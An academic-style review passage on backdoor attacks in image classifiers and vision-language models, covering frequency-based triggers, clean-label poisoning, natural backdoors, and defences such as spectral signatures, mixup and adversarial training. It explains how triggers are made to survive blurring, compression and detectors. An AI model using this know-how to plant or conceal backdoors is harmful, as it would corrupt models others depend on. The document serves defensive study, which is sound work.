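JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail, and blurring removes it too. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, give this as a reason to put triggers in low frequencies. They also argue that slightly changing these frequencies need not visibly reduce image quality.

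Their trigger changes three components of the image's cosine transform. A search chose these components from only the low frequencies in one version and from all frequencies in the other. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with false labels and a poisoning rate of 5%, then processed the test images before classifying them. The table compares the success rates with those of a small patch.

| Processing | Low-frequency trigger | Trigger from all frequencies | Small patch |
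|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.88% | 99.73% | 98.78% |
| Light blur | 98.52% | 7.81% | 15.11% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.75% | 9.54% | 97.85% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.93% | 8.54% | 92.59% |

Restricting the trigger to low frequencies did not weaken it on unprocessed images, and made it much more effective on blurred or compressed ones. But the small patch survived compression even better despite its sharp edges, so survival depends on more than frequency. The patch's strong contrast probably helped.

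The low-frequency trigger was also small in numerical terms. Its average PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 44.31 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about one and a half brightness levels. However, the vision experiments showed that PSNR is a poor guide to what people see.

"Low-frequency" is a broad category in this experiment. The search covered about 18% of the spectrum. If that region is a square, it extends to about 43% of the highest frequency in each direction, or nearly seven cycles across a CIFAR-10 image. The six-cycle wave on the road signs would count as low-frequency by this standard, although it is much finer than the ramp.

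Yang and colleagues found that a coarser pattern also survives blurring when the labels are correct. At one blur setting, the single-pixel checkerboard's success rate fell to 0.67%, while a checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks reached 70.84%. They altered 100 images for the coarser version instead of 20, so the block size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Avoiding detection is another reason to use low frequencies. In *Narcissus*, Zeng and colleagues report that their clean-label triggers contain many high-frequency artefacts, which a simple frequency-based defence can identify. The defence is inadequate when the attacker restricts the trigger to low frequencies.

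In an unusual case, the trigger is the absence of fine detail. *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attack that applies a low-pass filter to the whole picture and reports success at a poisoning rate of 1%. In a stricter version, only a filter with one particular cut-off activates the backdoor. This trigger adds no high frequencies, but the network may still use them, because it has to distinguish filtered pictures from unfiltered ones.

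### A test on vision-language models

In September 2026, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, tested which frequencies set off a backdoor in three vision-language models. Their trigger borrows from a second image, called the source. The Fourier transform gives each wave an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. They kept the phases of the clean picture, which preserve most of its layout, and mixed the amplitudes at selected frequencies:

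$$\tilde A = (1-\alpha)A_{\text{clean}} + \alpha A_{\text{source}}$$

The share α was 15% by default. With the full trigger, the models added the attacker's text to their captions for 98.4% to 99.8% of test images from Flickr8k, a collection of captioned photographs.

Prodhan and colleagues then restricted the trigger to one band of frequencies at a time. The last column gives the typical change to a pixel value, calculated from the PSNR they report.

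| Band kept | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | BLIP-2 | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 8.8 levels |
| Middle | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3 levels |
| High | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1 levels |

They conclude that the backdoor is mainly sensitive to low frequencies. Their results are good evidence that a low-frequency signal can set off a backdoor, but weak evidence that low frequencies work better than high ones, because the low-frequency change was about 43 times as large in squared error as the middle one and 70 times as large as the high one. Such a difference is likely with their mixing method, which replaces the same share of the amplitude in every band, because photographs have much more amplitude at low frequencies.

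In another of their experiments, a stronger trigger worked much better. Raising the source image's share from 5% to 25% increased the success rate from 31.6% to 94.0% on InstructBLIP and from 24.4% to 99.2% on BLIP-2. Even at 5%, the typical change was about 5.7 levels, more than four times that of the middle band. A trigger as weak as the middle or high band might have failed at any frequency.

The researchers also separated the bands only after the models had finished training, so the test shows which part of an existing trigger still works alone, not which triggers a model could learn. A model trained with a high-frequency trigger might respond to it reliably.

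The results for blurred images complicate this interpretation. Blurring removes mostly fine detail, so a backdoor that depends on low frequencies should survive it. On Flickr8k, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 75.9% for InstructBLIP, but from 98.4% to 8.5% for LLaVA. LLaVA may have needed some fine detail as well as the coarse signal, or the blur may have disrupted the trigger in another way.

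The attacker also has much more control here than in clean-label poisoning. Prodhan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters and trains the model. Poisoned examples made up 40% of their training data, and the attacker wrote the text that the model should produce. Their results are therefore weak evidence of which triggers a model would learn from a few altered images with correct captions.

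### Which claims about frequency survive

There is good evidence that triggers are often high-frequency among the patches, blends and faint patterns that Zeng and colleagues examined. But this reflects the designs researchers had chosen, and they have since made triggers without excess high-frequency content.

The earlier evidence on human vision and natural images also supports the claim that high frequency is an easy way to make a trigger both faint and distinctive in ordinary photographs. In the matched comparison by Yang and colleagues, the single-pixel checkerboard did much better than the one with 2 × 2 blocks. Under the same perturbation bound, the checkerboard reached 74.41% with one altered image, while a wave pattern like that of Barni and colleagues reached only 0.36% with 20.

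But high frequency alone is not enough. Random light and dark pixels contain plenty of fine detail, yet they failed in the same comparison. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) extended a trigger defined by its frequencies to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. To make it work, the attack used a magnitude of 50 instead of 30 and made the images' content harder to classify.

Triggers do not have to be high-frequency. The clearest example is the ramp on handwritten digits, because it is almost entirely low-frequency and worked with correct labels. The smooth triggers and those of Qiao and colleagues also worked on photographs, although with false labels.

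Researchers don't yet know whether fine detail has any advantage beyond being hard to see and rare in photographs. To find out, they would need to train a separate network for each frequency, from the coarsest wave to the finest, keeping the labels correct and altering the same images each time. They would also need to vary the direction and position of the waves, since Yang and colleagues got different results from vertical and horizontal stripes. A network trained on clean data would show how often each wave produces the target class without a backdoor.

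The waves should be equally strong, but strength can mean three things, and each calls for its own set of runs:

- **Equal pixel change.** Every wave has the same total squared change.
- **Equal separability.** Every wave has the same D, measured on the clean training images.
- **Equal visibility.** People detect every wave equally often at a fixed size on the screen.

In each set, the researchers would record how many altered images a trigger needs to reach a 50% success rate. If finer waves needed fewer images at equal pixel change, but all waves needed about the same number at equal separability, frequency would matter only because photographs vary less in fine detail. If finer waves still needed fewer images at equal separability, something about the network or its training would make them easier to learn. The runs at equal visibility would show whether a coarse trigger that people overlook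 can work with as few images as a fine one.

Repeating the experiment on digits, photographs and fabrics would show whether the answer depends on the data's natural frequency spectrum. Yang and colleagues' comparison covers only a small part of this design. It limited every pattern to the same maximum change per pixel, used one dataset, and included no regular pattern coarser than 2 × 2 blocks.

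## Whether a trigger differs in kind from an ordinary feature

According to the perceptual explanation, a trigger is special because it is a pattern that networks use and people don't. According to a rival explanation, a trigger is just another feature, and a network learns that a checkerboard indicates an airplane in the same way it learns that whiskers indicate a cat. On this view, many triggers are hard to see only because attackers don't want to get caught, and hidden detail has nothing to do with why backdoors work.

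### A hat and a tennis ball

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) supports the rival view with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats without changing the labels. Networks trained on these pictures shifted their predictions towards "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. This is clean-label poisoning with a visible trigger, but cats in hats also appear in ordinary photographs, so an inspector has no clear reason to reject the pictures. The pasted hats look only somewhat realistic, but the researchers expect that more careful editing could hide the change.

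The second example involves no poisoning. If someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of another object, a network trained on the original ImageNet may classify the picture as "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes networks more likely to label them "deer".

The tennis ball is weaker evidence than the hat. A picture of a dog in a hat contains no cat, but a picture of a dog with a tennis ball does contain a tennis ball, so the answer "tennis ball" is wrong only because ImageNet allows one label per picture. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, discuss a similar case, an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a catch. Its label is "tench", and ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant.

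### The strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function φ that gives 1 for some images and 0 for the rest. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains the trigger". The support of a feature is the set of training images for which it gives 1.

To define strength, they use the margin, which is the network's score for an image's label minus its highest score for any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when exactly k of the training images have it. The image under test is never among those k. The strength of the feature at k is the gain from one more such training image:

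$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If marked images have an average margin of 2.00 when the training set contains 250 of them, and 2.02 when it contains 251, the strength of the mark at 250 is 0.02. If one more picture containing grass raises the margin on grassy pictures by only 0.001, grass is a much weaker feature. If the margin is 9.00 with both 1,250 and 1,251 marked images, the strength of the mark at 1,250 has fallen to zero, even though the network still responds to the mark with a large margin.

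The researchers measured strength directly on CIFAR-10. They put a small red square on a random 1% of the training images, relabelled those images as one class, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the set. Each half usually contained between 220 and 280 of the 500 marked images. For each test image and each number k, they averaged the margin over the networks trained on exactly k marked images but not on the test image itself. The margin rose steadily with k on marked images but did not change on unmarked ones.

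### Why detection needs assumptions

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect triggers in general without assuming something about the data or the attack. For example, two identical datasets could contain images of cats in hats, with the hats added by an attacker in one and by the cats' owners in the other. A detector that uses only the images and labels must return the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one.

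They identify four assumptions behind existing defences and explain how each can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Altered and clean images form separate groups in the network's internal responses | An attacker who knows this can design a trigger that keeps them together |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Altered images do not help the network classify clean ones | Clean-label images still show their class, so they can help |
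| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few images |

The argument shows only that some triggers look like natural features. One-pixel checkerboard patterns are rare in photographs, and an inspector who knows this can look for them. This is an assumption about clean data, as Khaddaj and colleagues would point out, but decades of measurements of photographs support it.

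### Treating the strongest feature as the trigger

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset among those with the same number of supporting images. They justify this by the attacker's goal. The margin on triggered pictures is low without altered images and high with all of them, so the trigger's strength must be large at some number of altered images in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one instead.

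To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, they estimate how much each training image affects the margin on every other image. For an image z and a training subset S′, they fit weights so that

$$\text{margin on } z \;\approx\; \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The strength of a feature is roughly the average weight that its supporting images have on one another, minus the average weight that all other images have on them. Images with a trigger should form a group with unusually high weights on one another, since a network can learn the trigger only from images that contain it. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so the researchers used a search that starts from a random group and keeps swapping images in and out. They ran it 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. They scored each image by how often it ended up in a group, removed the top-scoring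 10% of the training set and trained again.

The table gives attack success rates for the four clean-label attacks tested. In the first two, adversarial changes weakened the image content, as in the work of Turner and colleagues.

| Attack | Stated poison ratio | No defence | Khaddaj and colleagues | Best of four earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark with weakened content | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
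| Mark with weakened content | 5% | 58.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Plain mark | 5% | 26.1% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Plain mark | 10% | 50.6% | 3.4% | 24.7% |

On four dirty-label attacks, the method cut success rates from 50–99% to at most 2.3%. One of the earlier methods did slightly better in six of the eight experiments, so the new method's clear advantage is on attacks that use plain marks and correct labels. The new method also lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

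The clean-label ratios are probably shares of the target class, although the paper defines the ratio as a share of the whole training set. Under that definition, 10% would be every image in the target class. That is unlikely for the last row, because clean accuracy stayed at about 87%, and Turner and colleagues found that marking a whole class made the network fail on unmarked images of that class.

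The assumption failed in one dirty-label experiment, with 5% of the images poisoned. The researchers scored how well estimated strength ranked marked images above unmarked ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Seven other experiments scored between 97 and 99.9, but this one scored 60.9. A random half of the training set contained about 1,250 marked images, so many that adding one more made no difference, and the estimated strength was therefore close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised the score to 99.3.

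This failure shows a gap in the justification, which guarantees that strength is large for some number of marked images but not for the number in the random subsets. The researchers used a list of the marked images to diagnose the problem, and a defender wouldn't have that list. The method also removes a fixed share of the data whether or not anyone has poisoned it. On a clean dataset, it would discard images that share some strong natural feature, such as a rare breed of dog.

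### Backdoors that nobody planted

If triggers are ordinary features, networks trained on clean data should have backdoors too. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for them in 56 models downloaded from the internet, 40 of which classified images. They counted a pattern or transformation, visible or not, as a natural backdoor if the model was accurate on ordinary inputs, applying it changed the model's answer on most inputs from the affected classes, and people would still give the original answer for the altered inputs.

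They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, detected 24, 53 and 65. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the network to classify 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images as a single class. The planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. The table gives average success rates on 20 CIFAR-10 networks for several kinds of trigger, each modelled on a known attack.

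| Kind of natural trigger | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Faint blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

The first row is weak evidence, and the patch result is more convincing. Tao and colleagues used limits on the size of each change in place of human judgement, and a person who sees half a car and half an airplane could reasonably answer "airplane".

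Most of these backdoors seem to come from the data. Triggers built to work on three networks also worked on networks with different designs, usually with success rates above 70%. Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks learn similar low-level spurious features from the same images.

These triggers may not all be natural in the sense that the hat is. The researchers found them by adjusting pixels until a trained network gave the wrong answer, which is also how people make adversarial images. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that process computer code, reserves "natural backdoor" for triggers that come from accidental correlations in clean training data, rather than applying it to any single change that happens to fool a model on many inputs. By that definition, a pattern found by searching pixels qualifies only if someone can trace it to the training images.

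A natural backdoor also gives an attacker less choice. A poisoner picks the pattern and the class before training and needs no access to the finished model. Tao and colleagues could only use patterns that already worked on each trained network, and they needed access to the model and at least a hundred images to find them.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how this affected a US intelligence research programme that ran backdoor-detection contests. In nine of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams' detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. These misclassified models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, though not in every round. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models had natural backdoors. In the report's chapter on the subject,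 the preferred term is "natural vulnerabilities", since "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

The programme's researchers also searched for effective patches on clean and poisoned models that classified road signs. Small patches on the sign sometimes worked very well, but only on poisoned models. In many of these cases, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on signs from a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong answer as that trigger. Once the researchers excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. Poisoning had therefore added a specific weakness to the background vulnerability that every model had.

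### A test for planted triggers

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue that a detector can often separate planted triggers from natural ones. Their example of a natural trigger is a patch 25 pixels wide, showing what look like a junco's eyes and beak, that made a clean ImageNet network misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. The patch works because it contains features that really distinguish the two birds.

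Their test compares two sets of internal units. The first is the smallest set that makes the network swap its answers when the researchers exchange the units' values between hummingbird and junco pictures. The second is the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the patch. If the sets overlap heavily, the trigger consists of features that separate the classes, and the test classifies it as natural. Otherwise, the test classifies it as planted. Adding the test to an existing scanner removed between 78% and 100% of false alarms on contest models, but the scanner missed up to 30% more of the planted triggers.

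The test measures how relevant a trigger is to the two classes, which is only a proxy for where the trigger came from. An attacker who builds a trigger from features of the target class, as in *Narcissus*, could cause the test to classify it as natural. If many cat owners photographed their cats in hats, the test could wrongly classify the hat as planted.

### Poisoned networks respond to other patterns too

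A network that has learned a feature should respond to more than one exact arrangement of pixels. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested this without the planted trigger or the training data. They combined a poisoned network with a noise-removing network and averaged the outputs over many noisy copies of each image. They then made large adversarial changes to a few images. Because of the averaging, these changes formed visible patches of colour instead of fine noise. A person picked out suspicious patches, and the researchers used a patch, or just its colour, as a new trigger.

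On a dirty-label network with five ImageNet classes, the best new trigger succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the planted one. On a clean-label network, the rates were 67.9% and 59.0%. Each rate comes from only 200 test images, so the smaller difference is uncertain. The new triggers often looked quite different from the planted one.

The same procedure mostly failed on clean networks. When people with no experience of backdoors tried it on contest models, their triggers succeeded on 97% of images for poisoned networks and 6% for clean ones. Tao and colleagues did find effective patches in every CIFAR-10 network they scanned, but they optimised every pixel of the patch, while Sun and colleagues cropped a piece of an altered image or filled a square with one colour. Poisoning adds a weakness that is much easier to find than those a thorough search can find in clean networks.

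Physical triggers are similarly imprecise. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports that poisoned networks also respond to realistic accessories that the attacker introduced by accident. Lookalike objects could replace Dao and colleagues' fake-beard trigger about half the time.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues argued that a backdoor can survive when its trigger stops working. They took dirty-label networks and measured the difference between each network's average internal response to images with and without the trigger, which they called the backdoor direction. Then they searched for small changes to each image that pushed the response in that direction. One repair method cut the planted triggers' success rates to 9–21%, but the new changes still succeeded on 74–87% of images.

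These results are weaker evidence than those of Sun and colleagues. The search produces a different change for each image, whereas a trigger is one pattern that works on many. An ordinary adversarial attack that didn't use the backdoor direction also succeeded on up to 99% of CIFAR-10 images with changes of at most 8 levels. Abad and colleagues don't report running their search on clean networks, so some of what survived repair may be the usual weakness to adversarial changes.

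### Shortcuts, spurious features and triggers

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, as when both have a common cause. Machine learning researchers seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on causation. The rest called a correlation spurious for one or more of four other reasons: it does not hold on new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), it could cause harm (80), or a person would not use it (53). Bell and Wang conclude that the label usually reflects what a developer wants from the model, and rarely the data alone.

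"Shortcut" describes how a pattern relates to the training labels, and "trigger" describes its effect on a trained model, so the same pattern can be both. The hat is a shortcut in the training data and a trigger at test time. A grassy background may be a shortcut for "cow" but not a trigger, if adding grass to a picture of a car doesn't change the model's prediction. The junco's beak is a trigger but not a shortcut, because beaks help distinguish one bird from another.

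### Four hard cases

If triggers differ in kind from other features, some property should separate planted patterns from accidental ones. Two accidental patterns make good tests of this. The first is a metal token that technicians place on patients for chest X-rays. Bell and Wang describe a network that learned to predict pneumonia partly by detecting the token, which helped because hospitals positioned it differently and had different rates of disease. The second is a photographer's watermark that appears mainly on pictures of one class, like the source tag on horse pictures in Pascal VOC.

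| Pattern | Added to control the model | Easy to see | Part of what the label means | Frequency in its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token on X-rays | No | Yes | No | Common |
| Photographer's watermark | No | Yes | No | Often common |
| Faint checkerboard on airplanes | Yes | No | No | Rare |
| Hat pasted on cats | Yes | Yes | No | Chosen by the attacker |

Planted patterns differ from accidental ones by definition, because someone intended them, but a network can't respond to that intent when it trains only on pixels and labels. A hat has the same effect whoever put it there. Accidental patterns can also be abused, since someone who knew about the token could move it on an X-ray to influence the diagnosis. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame and whether anyone plans to use the pattern.

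Visibility more clearly fails to distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature, because the hat is as easy to see as the watermark. Rarity distinguishes them slightly better. Yang and colleagues put their checkerboard on only 20 of 5,000 airplanes, whereas accidental shortcuts are usually common in their class. But attackers can add hats to as many images as they are allowed to alter, and cats in hats are rare in ordinary photographs too. Unlike the hat, the checkerboard is rare in photographs of every class, which makes it easy for a network to separate.

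None of the four patterns is part of what the label means, so relevance to the label separates them from whiskers or wings but not from one another. The token is the least clear case because it carries true information about the hospital, and therefore about how likely the disease is. Bell and Wang use it to show how the reasons for calling a correlation spurious differ. A critic could object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, that the network will make errors at a new hospital, that a physician would ignore the token, or that the errors could harm patients.

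Failure on new data, the reason researchers give most often, applies poorly to backdoors because new photographs don't contain the trigger unless somebody adds it.

None of these properties makes triggers a separate kind of feature. The rival view is therefore right that a network learns a planted pattern in the same way as an accidental one.

### Relevance as the mismatch

Defenders of the perceptual explanation can accept this and reply that the mismatch between people and models involves what people treat as relevant as well as what they can see. An annotator sees the hat and still answers "dog", because a hat is no evidence that an animal is a cat, but a network trained on the altered pictures learns to use the hat as evidence. Likewise, a physician can see the X-ray token but has no reason to consult it.

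The rival view also depends on this kind of human judgement, although its definitions leave it out. By the definition that Khaddaj and colleagues use, "contains a cat" is a very strong feature. If someone pastes a large cat over a picture of a dog, the network will correctly label the image "cat". If a hat is the trigger for "cat", pasting the hat onto the picture produces the same label, but the label is wrong. The definitions of support and strength can't explain this difference, because it comes from what people mean by "cat". Tao and colleagues explicitly include human judgement by requiring that people's answers stay the same.

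Relevance is also a matter of degree. A beak helps a birdwatcher tell a junco from a hummingbird, but only if it is on the bird. The network in Liu and colleagues' example used beaks too, but it did so even when the beak was in the corner of the picture, detached from a body.

So the rival view is right that a backdoor doesn't need hidden detail. But such detail sometimes matters, because people can overlook a faint pattern that a network easily detects.

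Almost any wrong answer from a network involves something that people would treat as irrelevant, so the broader version of the mismatch does little to explain which patterns will work as triggers. That explanation has to come from separability and the conditions of training. What people treat as relevant also changes with their instructions, so for visible triggers the mismatch depends as much on the task people are given as on how they see.

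## What the mismatch implies for defences

A clean-label backdoor forms only if all four premises hold, so a defender needs to break just one. Inspecting the training images more closely works against the first premise, that a label check confirms only the visible content. Filters that remove faint patterns work against the third, and changes to the training procedure work against the second and fourth. Other methods search the network for traces of any backdoor that has formed. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collect 27 defences in one test library and describe an arms race in which each method depends on an assumption that a later attack soon breaks.

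Most of the evidence on defences comes from attacks with false labels. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that researchers had largely overlooked clean-label attacks. About 73% of the defences relied on tests with MNIST or CIFAR-10. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), a study of how model repair depends on the data used for it, includes seven attacks, only one of which is clean-label. Recent clean-label attacks have survived many published defences.

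### Checking labels and verifying images

More careful label checks don't help, because every label is already correct. Inspectors would have to look for signs of alteration instead, and professionals are poor at this. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the altered images with intact labels, which was close to chance.

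Annotators' failure to notice triggers also undermines defences that need a set of images known to be clean. For CIFAR-10, such sets range from 100 to 10,000 images. In the study that Han and colleagues cite, five of these defences stopped working when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. A frequency-based detector did worse than random selection when its set of 100 included one poisoned image. If a defender draws 1,000 images from a training set with a 1% poisoning rate, about ten will carry the trigger. Annotators who miss 86% of them will leave eight or nine in the set, nearly 1%.

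Han and colleagues propose keeping the poisoned images that a thorough inspection finds, and using them as examples. They train a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. Each unverified image i then gets a score from the verified images j:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here g_j is 1 if example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, s_ij is the similarity between images i and j, and a larger τ gives the closest examples more weight. With one poisoned example at a similarity of 0.9, one clean example at 0.7 and τ = 10, the score is 0.88, so the image is probably poisoned.

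The method was the only defence in the comparison that suppressed the *Narcissus* attack and three variants of the attack from *Wicked Oddities* without discarding too much data. The one alternative that achieved a much lower attack success rate discarded so many images that the final network's accuracy fell below 50%. The spread of verified clean images across classes mattered more than their number. The method's weakness is that somebody must first find a few poisoned images, perhaps during a forensic investigation after an incident.

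### Removing faint detail

Blurring and compression can stop triggers made of faint, fine detail, but they don't reliably stop coarser or higher-contrast ones. Blurring stopped the single-pixel checkerboard but not a coarser one, and a small high-contrast patch survived heavy JPEG compression.

It also matters when the defender applies the filter. A network that learned the trigger at full strength may not respond to a blurred version at test time. If the defender blurs the training images too, the network can learn the blurred trigger. Blurring is a linear operation, so it can be written as a matrix A that multiplies the list of pixel values. The trigger δ becomes Aδ, and the covariance Σ of the photographs becomes AΣAᵀ. If A is invertible,

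$$(A\delta)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(A\delta) = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The blur weakens the trigger and the photographs' own fine detail together, so the separability D stays the same. Blurring the training set reduces separability only if it erases some frequencies completely, or weakens the trigger so much that rounding to whole brightness levels destroys it. Many practical blurs are too mild to do either. For example, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* uses for comparison a blur that mixes 70% of a blurred copy with 30% of the original, so at least 30% of the finest detail remains.

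Defenders can also flip, shrink or rotate test images, since a fixed trigger may stop working if its position or appearance changes. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) proposed this defence but also reported that an attacker who prepares for it can evade it.

A more elaborate filter uses a diffusion model to remove trigger features and restore the clean ones. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, one such filter lowered the attack success rate from 98.27% to 78.28% on a subset of CIFAR-10 and from 72.44% to 51.20% on ten ImageNet classes.

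### Looking for unusual internal responses

If altered images look normal to people, they may still look unusual inside the network. A method called spectral signatures takes the network's internal response r_i to each image of a class, finds the direction v in which these responses vary most, and scores each image by its distance from the average along that direction:

$$\text{score}_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

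If the poisoned images have false labels, the "airplane" class contains both airplanes and marked frogs, and the direction of greatest variation is likely to separate them. When the labels are correct, every image in the class shows an airplane, so that direction may instead separate airplanes in flight from airplanes on a runway.

A rare mark must shift the response by a very large amount to dominate the variation within a class. A mark that shifts the response by Δ in a share π of the class adds a variance of π(1 − π)Δ². If the largest ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1, a mark on 300 of 5,000 airplanes must shift the response by about 4.2 to add as much variance, and a mark on 20 must shift it by about 15.8.

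In experiments, this sign is indeed often missing. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that spectral signatures gave no outlying scores for its clean-label attack. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) gives the general reason: clean-label images stay within or near the normal range of the data.

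In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu tested spectral signatures and a related method that groups images by the network's internal responses to them. On CIFAR-10 with false labels and a poisoning rate of 5%, the two methods had detection rates of 81.6% and 100%. With correct labels, the detection rates were about 50%, 10% and 5% at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. At those poisoning rates, 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class is poisoned, so the methods did about as well as picking images from the class at random. But the clean-label networks had also undergone adversarial training, so the correct labels may not be the only cause of the lower detection rates.

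Searching for the strongest feature instead of an outlier did better on plain marks, but that method also depends on assumptions about the attack.

### Isolating images that the network learns early

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) relies on networks fitting poisoned images faster than ordinary ones. Early in training, it tries to hold the loss on each image near a threshold by raising the loss whenever it falls below. The loss on poisoned images drops so quickly that it stays below the threshold anyway. The method sets these images aside and later trains the network to unlearn their link to the target class.

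A defence that isolates fast-learned images may miss poisoned images with correct labels. In the simple model of competing evidence, a network that can already recognise a clear airplane has a loss of only 0.007 on it, with or without a mark. If the attacker has weakened the content so that it points to another class, the loss is about 3.05 until the trigger gains weight, so the image looks unusually hard. A trigger on 20 of 50,000 images also gets only 20 chances to gain weight in each pass through the data. The defence may also remove clean images, because networks learn some ordinary classes early, as they did with zebras.

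Adversarial training has had mixed results. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested it on Turner and colleagues' attack, which weakens the content of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 88.6% to zero and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 83.4%. On CIFAR-100, the success rate fell only from 98.7% to 86.0%, and clean accuracy fell by eight points. Poisoned images with correct labels can therefore show the warning sign, but a defender can't count on it.

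How well loss separates poisoned images from clean ones depends on how much of the network the defender trains. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a dataset in which the two groups had clearly different losses when the researchers trained the whole network. When they trained only the final layer, many clean images had low losses too, and loss no longer separated the groups.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, use early learning without picking out individual images. They add a small branch that connects the input directly to the classifier. In the first few passes through the data, this branch responds more strongly to triggers than the main network does, but is worse at classifying ordinary images. Extra terms in the loss then push the branch and the main network to learn different things. After training, the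 defender deletes the branch, which should remove most of the backdoor.

The researchers warn that the small branch may not capture a complex trigger early, and the main network may learn it instead. Part of their evidence also depends on false labels. In the main network, poisoned images often lay near their true class rather than the class on their label, but with correct labels the two classes are the same. Abad, Krček and colleagues tested an older method that also traps the backdoor in a replaceable part of the network. Against *Narcissus* on CIFAR-100, it left an attack success rate of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

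### Augmentation and image mixing

Turner and colleagues found that random flips and crops stopped attacks that put a mark in one corner of the image, but not attacks that put marks in all four. Stronger augmentation mixes images from different classes. Mixup averages two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image covers.

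Mixing should be especially useful against clean-label poisoning because it creates the counterexamples that the training set lacks. If mixup blends a marked airplane equally with a frog, the mark appears in an image labelled only half "airplane". In the 2023 journal version of their study, Gao and colleagues found that both techniques weakened clean-label attacks with a plain patch but worked poorly against the same patch with false labels. Mixing is one of the few defences that make an attack harder when its labels are correct.

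### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters each image in the most damaging way that a fixed rule allows, and trains the network to give the correct label anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i)} L(F_\theta(x_i'),\, z_i)$$

Adversarial training trains the network on the most damaging permitted version of each image, usually with a limit on how much each pixel can change. If the network starts to treat a faint checkerboard as a sign of airplanes, the most damaging change to a frog photograph may be to add that checkerboard, and training then teaches the network to answer "frog" anyway. But a limit of eight brightness levels is too small to add a black-and-white square to a frog photograph or remove one from an airplane photograph, so the training set still contains no evidence that the square is not a sign of airplanes.

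Weng and colleagues found that this training makes the problem worse when the marks are visible. They put a small sticker on correctly labelled images and used a limit of eight levels for the photographs.

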